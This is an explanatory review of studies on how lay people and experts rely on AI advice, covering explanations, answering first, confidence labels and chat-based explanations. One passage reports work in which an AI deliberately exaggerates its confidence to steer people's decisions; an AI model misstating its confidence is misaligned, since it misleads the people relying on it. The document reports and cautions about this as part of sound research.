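The explanation with the least support is that radiologists resist AI because reading images is central to their professional identity. Gaube and colleagues asked participants how strongly they identified with their profession and how much they valued their autonomy. Radiologists still rated AI-labelled advice lower after the analysis accounted for these answers, and the answers did not predict who accepted wrong advice. The chess players' stated desire for control also did not predict whether they kept their own answers.

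### Do explanations make experts less dismissive?

The Danish doctors who ignored the AI tool were more likely to be sceptical of it and to complain that it was opaque. If opacity makes experts reject good advice, explanations should help. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In their study, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and about half of each group also saw a heat map.

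| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: followed right predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers: followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heat maps made both groups less likely to reject correct predictions. The factory workers also caught more of the AI's mistakes, while the radiologists seem to have caught fewer. The AI was wrong about only five of the X-rays, so the radiologists' decline may be due to chance. But a real difference is plausible, because the factory workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one and easily see whether a highlighted component was missing. A highlighted patch of lung is harder to check, and may just make the AI's answer more convincing.

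Explanations may also have little effect on the most confident people. In Schaffer and colleagues' game, some players saw a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish. The chart raised the share of advice followed from about 30% to 40% among players who claimed the least familiarity with the game, but had no clear effect on the others.

### When is an expert right to reject the advice?

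An AI system can be more accurate than an expert overall and still be wrong in some cases that the expert gets right. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history made radiologists more accurate. They also found that an ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own would have outperformed the AI alone, which means the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

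Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. She would do better to always follow the AI than to always follow her own judgement, which would be right only 30 times. But in 20 of those 30 cases, the patient's notes show what the AI has misread, such as a scar from an old operation. If she overrules the AI in those 20 cases and follows it in the other 80, she will be right 90 times. The notes give her a reason to reject the AI's advice only in those 20 cases.

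An AI system's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular case. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a system that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its advice was good overall but worse in complex cases, where doctors may want help most.

Rejecting correct advice can also be a side effect of reasonable caution. The accuracy figures that Senoner and colleagues report are enough to work out how many mistakes of each kind their AI and an average radiologist made.

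| | AI alone | Radiologist with score | Radiologist with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions missed (of 7) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| False alarms (of 43 healthy X-rays) | 3 | 13.8 | 9.8 |

Without heat maps, the radiologists rejected more than a quarter of the AI's right predictions. Most of those rejections were false alarms, but the same caution helped them find lesions that the AI had missed. Compared with the AI alone, each radiologist prevented about 1.3 missed lesions and raised nearly 11 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. With the heat map, it only has to be about five times as harmful. A missed cancer could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary scan, so counting every rejected right answer as an equal mistake may make reasonable caution look like under-reliance.

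### Cadets and civilians

Rejecting a right answer can also be disastrous. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026). They compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries responded to advice in a similar task.

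Military cadets and members of the public judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The difference remained after adjusting for how well people had done in practice rounds. The cadets knew more about AI, but the researchers surveyed them in 2025 and the public in 2022, so the cadets' military training may not explain the difference.

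Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. That can't be right, because they had correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice and most of them must have agreed with the correct advice from the start. Kahn and colleagues apparently counted this agreement as rejection because the cadets didn't change their answers.

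The labels provide a better test of algorithm aversion. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI (6.5%) as for the human analyst (6.1%). Testing made more difference. They changed 8.5% of their answers if the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% if it hadn't.

### Experts who trust AI too much

The primary care doctors hardly lost accuracy when an AI system misdiagnosed skin conditions, but wrong advice has misled other experts much more. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. The least experienced were right 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right.

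Training in AI may not be enough to protect experts from wrong advice either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave a language model's advice on six cases to physicians who had trained in using AI. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

PsyPost reports on a study, co-written by the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou, in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions if they believed that an AI system had made them rather than a human colleague. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, and it suggests that human reviewers may be less likely to correct an unfair grade if they think an AI system gave it.

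Specialists in AI can overtrust explanations too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use tools that explain machine-learning models, including one based on SHAP. The data scientists often overtrusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Like the AI students who admired a robot's unexplained numbers, they were used to this kind of output, and that familiarity may have made it seem easier to understand than it was.

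## Which designs keep people thinking for themselves?

Training in AI may not protect even experts from wrong advice, so some researchers have tried changing what the screen shows instead. A designer can control whether and when the AI's answer appears, and what people see beside it.

A design that makes people reject wrong advice isn't necessarily good. Removing the AI would end overreliance, but people would also lose its correct advice.

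### Answering before the AI does

A human-first design gives people a view of their own to compare with the AI's advice, so that they don't start from the advice.

Xu and colleagues compared this with an AI-first order in their skin-disease experiments. AI-first participants answered with the AI's verdict on the screen and again after it disappeared, so everyone made two decisions about each image. Among lay people, the share who were deferential (correct only when the AI was) was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first order. Among doctors who saw language-model text, it was 19 points higher, the largest increase for any kind of help. The order did not reliably change either group's final accuracy.

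Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it clear evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. After they adjusted for other differences, the increase among lay people was not significant for any of the four kinds of help (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Each group had only about 19 doctors, so a 19-point difference is about four people. Most doctors would probably count as deferential even if they ignored the AI.

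Some earlier experiments also support answering first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In one, by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, by Green and Chen, answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI.

Spillner and colleagues' own experiment exposed a weakness of the design. They asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Most participants also saw an explanation. For one student, some of these explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the plainly wrong option, and 87% of the people shown it missed it. That student's case was the easiest of the 15, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason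 to read on.

The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the other cases. People spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first, and they almost never changed an answer that matched the AI's. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion.

People who answer first therefore notice their disagreements with the AI but hardly examine the mistakes they share with it. On a yes-or-no task, someone who is right 70% of the time when working alone will share about 30% of the AI's mistakes, and more if the same cases are hard for both. Zewe reports a possible remedy, in which people would give their own diagnosis and the AI would then suggest other conditions to consider. This would raise alternatives even when the AI agreed with the user, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a system.

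### Making people wait or ask

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion straight away. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

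Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to keep people thinking for themselves when they get AI advice. Participants had to swap ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One design made them answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they simply saw each suggestion with an explanation.

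They also liked the forcing designs less, and the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones they found frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital can require staff to use an unpopular design, but people who dislike a mole-checking app can delete it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator, Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such friction but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. If so, it would be hardest to get lay people to use these designs, although they have the least knowledge to fall back on.

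Forcing people to think may also fail when thinking isn't enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced. Predicting violence, like the puzzling biographies described earlier, is difficult even for someone who thinks hard about it, whereas swapping the rice in a meal takes some thought and a little everyday knowledge.

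Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, where a full explanation makes mistakes easy to spot, withholding part of it seems to remove more help than the added thought makes up for.

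### Does it help to enjoy thinking?

Some people enjoy mental effort more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues found that their forcing designs mostly benefited people who scored high on it. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that people who scored low found the task more mentally demanding and the system more complex. Designs meant to protect everyone could therefore leave low scorers further behind.

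Later results partly support this. In the study of partial explanations, people high in need for cognition also benefited more from explanations. In the psychiatric study, the forcing designs failed particularly among people who scored low on this trait.

Cau and Spano found no such difference in their own experiment. Their 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications, and most saw an AI system's prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Among the 192 who saw explanations, people with high and low scores did not differ reliably in accuracy (p = 0.78) or reported mental effort (p = 0.47). Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less in complex tasks.

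The trait may instead matter mainly when people have to do something to get the information. In a music recommendation experiment that Cau and Spano describe, people had to open the explanations themselves. The explanations raised the confidence of people who scored low on the trait and lowered the confidence of those who scored high. In a follow-up where the explanations were always visible, the researchers found no effect of the trait on how people perceived them. The explanations in Cau and Spano's own study were also always visible.

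*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined the loan data with data from a similar study of job applications and looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and showed low confidence. Some participants had seen feature attributions for the case in front of them, and others had seen rules or summaries of the model's general behaviour. The effect of feature attributions depended on participants' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy thinking. Among people low in need for cognition, the odds of copying the wrong answer were about 60% lower with feature attributions than with rules or summaries. Among those high in it, the odds were about twice as high with feature attributions.

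People who like to think may have studied the feature weights and found reasons to agree. But the finding is based on only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.041). The paper also reports copying rates of 11% to 28%, while its statistical model implies rates of 62% to 81% for the hiring task. It would be premature to give people different screens based on a personality questionnaire.

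### Arguments for and against the answer

A designer can show the evidence for and against the AI's answer instead of delaying that answer. If the AI diagnoses melanoma, a two-sided explanation would list the mole's ragged border as evidence for the diagnosis and its even colour as evidence against it. Someone who knows little about moles would at least see that the diagnosis is open to dispute.

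*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 and judged whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were right. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

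The researchers divided people into five groups of about 25. One saw only the answers. Others also saw an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, or the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering. The last group saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots usually display.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) |
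|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Argument for | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% |

The two-sided explanation produced the least overreliance, and less under-reliance than the answer alone. But people who saw it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the reasoning trace. The reasoning trace group accepted more of the wrong answers and rejected fewer of the right ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

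The differences are also small. The percentages for the two-sided explanation and for the answer alone are consistent with 96 judgements each. On that basis, people accepted 45 wrong answers with the explanation and 52 without it. A gap of seven could easily be due to chance, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests.

Before seeing each of the AI's answers, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

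| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |

People who might have solved the problem did best when shown both sides, perhaps because they knew enough to weigh the arguments. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the raw trace. When they accepted an answer, it was wrong 43.9% of the time with the trace, 45.9% with both sides and 53.6% with the one-sided argument. Even the best of these groups was only somewhat more accurate than chance, which is 50%.

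The two-sided explanation seems to have harmed the judgements of people who knew the solution. They had already written down their own answer, and an argument against a correct answer may have made them doubt it. But few people in any group said they knew a solution, and 61.5% could mean as few as eight correct judgements out of 13.

Two-sided explanations take longer to read than a bare answer and are less satisfying than one-sided explanations, which argue only for the AI's answer. In 72.4% of cases, participants said two-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations. Neither kind could really show them this, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both after seeing the answer.

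### Evidence without a recommendation

A two-sided explanation still starts from the AI's answer. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which doesn't give an answer. The user names a possible diagnosis, the system responds with evidence about it, and the user can then name another. Miller contrasts this with systems that recommend and defend one option. The aim is to help people compare hypotheses, which they are less likely to do once they have a recommendation to accept or reject.

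*Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) tested the idea with real cases of children's broken forearms from a hospital's records. The participants were 11 doctors (the experts) and 10 medical students (the novices). Each participant used two versions of a system. One recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and highlighted the patient data behind them. The other gave feedback on whichever diagnoses and treatments the user chose to explore.

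Specialists scripted everything both versions displayed. In three of the 12 cases, they deliberately miscalculated how far the bone had shifted, which made the system favour an unsuitable treatment. De Vries and colleagues report that only the novices tended to over-rely on the version without a recommendation. They suggest that novices, unlike experts, may not know enough to use evidence on its own.

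The data barely support this. None of the differences between experts and novices was significant, and the p-value for accuracy on the flawed cases was 0.211. Novices scored 0.70 points lower on those cases without a recommendation, but the published spread of their scores implies a standard error of about 0.70, so it isn't clear that their score fell at all. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the differences, because a note under its results defines plus and minus signs in the opposite way from what its conclusion requires.

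On the interpretation that fits the study's conclusion, both groups were slightly more accurate overall, and more confident, when they got a recommendation. If so, leaving it out means people miss a good answer whenever the AI has one. These differences may also be due to chance. And because the novices were medical students, we can't tell from this study how a parent would cope with evidence but no recommendation.

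Other evidence suggests that this design also depends on the user's willingness to think. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an explanation without a recommendation before they decided. Those high in need for cognition learned more about the task than those low in it. The design didn't force anyone to wait or to answer first, so the trait seems to matter in at least some designs without such requirements.

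Evaluative AI also leaves the user to choose which hypotheses to examine, so a doctor who suspects a simple fracture can still show confirmation bias by asking only about that diagnosis.

### Showing how sure the system is

The simplest addition to an answer is a measure of the AI's confidence. A person could then follow the advice when confidence is high and think harder when it is low. This helps only if the AI is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher.

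In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI answered half of the puzzles correctly. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had answered only 26% correctly.

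In the study, a confidence label counted as calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was the other way round. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points with miscalibrated ones.

They also measured both reliance errors. The first column below compares how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept their own. The second compares how often people who started out wrong rejected the AI's right answer with how often they accepted it. The figures are odds ratios, and a value below 1 means the mistake was less common than the better choice.

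| AI's stated confidence | Gave in to wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People tended to follow advice the AI gave with high confidence and ignore advice it gave with low confidence. Even when the AI was confident and wrong, people who already had the right answer kept it more often than not. The larger problem was that people rejected good advice when it was labeled low-confidence, although most of them needed it.

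Participants could have produced these results just by believing the labels, although Fregosi and colleagues suggest they may have sensed when the labels were miscalibrated. A miscalibrated wrong answer was always a confident one, so the odds ratio for giving in to wrong advice was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence labels. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

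The definition of "calibrated" here is also unusually generous. In the calibrated cases, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, so people could tell from the label alone whether an answer was right. A real calibrated system is still wrong on about one in ten of the answers it scores at 90% confidence, and people can't tell from the score which ones.

Real scores also leave people to decide what to do when confidence is low, and the best choice depends on how accurate they are on their own. Suppose a system assesses 100 moles, 50 with high confidence and 50 with low confidence, and is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Someone who accepts all its advice gets 75 right. A dermatologist who follows only the confident advice and judges 70% of the other moles correctly herself gets 45 + 35 = 80. A lay user who does the same but judges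 only half of the other moles correctly gets 45 + 25 = 70, because the low scores lead him to reject advice that is more accurate than his own judgment.

This may be why an AI that exaggerates its confidence can sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which such an AI improved people's accuracy. They warn against doing this in high-stakes settings, where the person remains accountable and cannot notice the exaggeration.

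Showing the AI's confidence takes almost none of the user's time. In the puzzle experiment, people rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice. In Cau and Spano's loan study, low confidence raised the mental effort people reported, which designers might want if they are trying to get people to think.

### Better judgement or just less trust?

Overreliance can fall because people judge the AI's answers better or because they grow more suspicious of all of them. Take Ana from the earlier example, who follows 95% of the AI's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Suppose a delay makes her more suspicious of every answer, and both figures drop by 20 points. Her overreliance falls from 75% to 55%, but if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, her correct decisions also fall, from 81 to 69.

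A design improves Ana's judgement only if it widens the gap between the two figures. The gap was 20 points both before and after the delay, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

There is little evidence that cognitive forcing widens the gap. Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced overreliance, but suspicion like Ana's could also explain that drop. Palod and colleagues cite a later study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several interventions, tested with language models, reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

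People seem to be more selective when they see a two-sided explanation than when they see an answer with no explanation. They accepted 7.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. Compared with people who saw only the argument in favour, they accepted 11.1 points fewer of the wrong answers but also 6.3 points fewer of the right ones. Much of that difference was therefore general caution. If these rates stayed the same for AI systems of any quality, the one-sided argument would lead to more correct judgements whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time (11.1 ÷ 17.4). Many systems in use are more accurate than that. Two-sided explanations could still be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

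In the skin-disease experiments, answering first could have helped people reject wrong advice more than right advice, even though accuracy was the same in both orders. Right advice was five times as common as wrong advice, so if answering first made lay people reject wrong advice 10 points more often and right advice 2 points more often, their overall accuracy would not change. But the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice would widen by 8 points. The larger share of deferential people in the AI-first order may be a sign of such an effect. To confirm it, Xu and colleagues would need to compare the two orders separately for right and wrong advice.

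Evaluative AI gives people no advice to follow or reject, so neither rate applies to it directly. Researchers could instead count how often people choose the wrong treatment after seeing misleading evidence and how often they disregard sound evidence. De Vries and colleagues measured accuracy on the flawed cases, which covers only the first of these errors.

Confidence labels widened the gap in the puzzle experiment when they matched the AI's accuracy and narrowed it when they didn't. The labels in real systems fall between these two cases. Cau and Spano used a real model with a stated accuracy of 83%, but it was right about only five of the eight loan applications that participants judged. High confidence more than tripled the odds that participants would follow its prediction. Participants tended to reject correct predictions made with low confidence and accept wrong ones made with high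 confidence.

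## How should explanations differ for lay people and experts?

Most of the studies described so far gave every participant the same screen, so they can't show whether patients and doctors need different ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students correctly, with suggestions from GPT-4 that included either a written explanation or highlighted words. Written explanations increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting did neither. Experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. Written explanations might therefore lead experts to accept more advice, both good and bad.

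### Arrows on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the X-rays from their experiment with the fictional CHEST-AI. This time every suggested diagnosis was correct, and about half came with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the image. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine.

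The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the other physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The 2.3-point difference doesn't show that the arrows helped the other physicians more, because its standard error, estimated from the published p-values, is about 3.5 points. The radiologists also had less room to improve, because they were already right in most cases.

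All the advice was right, so any agreement with it counted as a correct answer. Arrows that merely made the advice more convincing would have produced the same gain. The study couldn't test what arrows do when the advice is wrong. Its results are most relevant to emergency physicians who read X-rays at night without a radiologist, if the AI is very accurate.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's vocabulary

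The melanoma system described earlier explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, naming recognised characteristics and outlining them on the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists who used a newer version. Each diagnosed 16 images with only the AI's diagnosis to help, then diagnosed them again with its explanations as well.

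The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image out of 16. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was unrelated to experience. Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the images again.

The dermatologists' eyes also paused on more points when they had explanations. Chanda and colleagues treat these pauses as a sign of mental effort, but the screens with explanations had more to look at. The listed characteristics fully determined the diagnosis in the original system, but they may not in the newer one, because the researchers added a separate output layer to make its diagnoses more accurate.

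### Reasoning steps or a list of diagnoses?

Doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses before choosing one, so a ranked list from an AI system should suit them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

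| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first in list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it wasn't.

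Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a short answer, so Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors notice the model's mistakes may hold only in comparison with the list. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice than those who saw a short answer, because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

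A doctor who sees a list of five diagnoses may assume that the correct one is among them. One patient had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step argument correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but the list did not include melanoma. However, the list format also produced more wrong first diagnoses than the other formats, and these may have been unusually tempting mistakes.

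Detailed text may be safer for experts than for lay people. These radiologists followed wrong advice no more often when it was given as detailed text than as a short answer, whereas wrong advice reduced lay people's accuracy in judging moles more when a language model explained it. But the two experiments differed in almost every other respect, so this is only weak evidence.

### Pictures, words or both?

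The format lay people prefer may not be the one they understand best. In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues compared visual and written explanations for people with different levels of expertise. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them less well. Combining the two formats improved their understanding. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues extended this comparison to recommendations in a health app. They noted that researchers had barely explored how to design explanations for lay users in critical areas such as health.

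Adding text to an explanation can also make people feel they understand more without improving their understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people AI explanations such as heat maps and SHAP charts, with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. Ratings rose most among people who had seen the fewest AI explanations before.

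The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the charts better. Their analysis suggests that people trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it. If so, a fluent but mistaken text could also increase trust.

### Does it help to ask questions?

A conversation lets people ask about whatever they don't follow, including things developers would not think to explain. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people who had never been involved in explainable AI research. Some discussed an explanation of an image classifier with a specially trained chatbot, some discussed it with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest reread it for 15 minutes. Before and after these sessions, participants looked at explanations from three classifiers and chose the one they expected to be most accurate on new images.

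People who used the special chatbot improved most on this test and also felt that they understood more. But the study covered four explanation methods, leaving only five people for each combination of method and group. The researchers also picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more plausible explanations. People could therefore score well by choosing the most plausible explanation, which in practice may not be faithful to how the classifier works.

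A larger experiment found that conversation could make reliance worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications before and after seeing predictions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

| Help with the prediction | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
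| None | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard with five kinds of explanation | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with preset questions | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Preset chat steered towards the user's own criteria | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

People who chatted freely took nearly three times as long as those given no explanation but were no more accurate. They also gave up almost all their correct answers when the AI disagreed. Differences in accuracy between the five groups could be due to chance. He et al. say the preset chat improved understanding, but their test showed no reliable advantage over the dashboard.

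They also report that the GPT-4 group had the worst objective understanding. They measured this by comparing the three features that people said had most influenced their own decision with those that SHAP ranked highest. Someone who knew exactly which features the AI had used, but disagreed with it, would get a low score.

Chat may also add little to good written guidance. In a preliminary study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with a deliberately flawed model. Those with a chat assistant and those with a fixed set of questions and answers did equally well at predicting rentals, understanding the model and finding its errors. Neither group used the help much, and the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

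A chatbot that told people what an explanation couldn't show had better results. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people and found that a second explanation did not reliably correct a mistaken reading of the first. They then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides one that can.

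In their experiment, 316 people, most with little knowledge of AI, looked at explanations of credit decisions. The chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the results for people who saw feature attributions.

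| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chat that states limits | Chat that states limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Four the explanation could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Six it could not answer | 37% | 50% | 73% |

The last row follows from the other two. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60% overall, so the chats may partly have taught people to choose that response more often. But accuracy also rose on the questions people could answer from the explanation, which suggests they understood it better. The chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no comparison group spent that extra time reading the same information. The test measured only understanding, not whether people would reject a wrong decision.

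The chatbot may help even more if it asks people for explanations as well as giving them. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) reports signs that people understood a topic better when a language model encouraged them to explain it themselves. This was only a correlation, so the encouragement may not have caused the improvement.

### What gives people good reason to trust a system?

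An explanation is at best indirect evidence that an AI system is reliable, and the system's past results are more direct evidence. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared the two in experiments with 1,511 people recruited online. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing those of an AI system. Some saw bar charts of the features that influenced the AI's estimates, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

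The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a person starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A final estimate of 80% gives 1.25 because the person has moved past the AI's estimate, and 20% gives −0.25 because they have moved away from it. Ahn and colleagues call this weight behavioural trust, though it measures reliance.

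Learning the outcomes raised the weight people gave the AI's estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by about half as much or less, and not reliably. But outcome feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment. Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. They moved past the AI's estimate in 21.3% of cases with feedback, compared with 8.5% without it, and away from the estimate in 6.6%, compared with 3.2%. When following the AI had made their estimate worse, people relied on it less in the next case.

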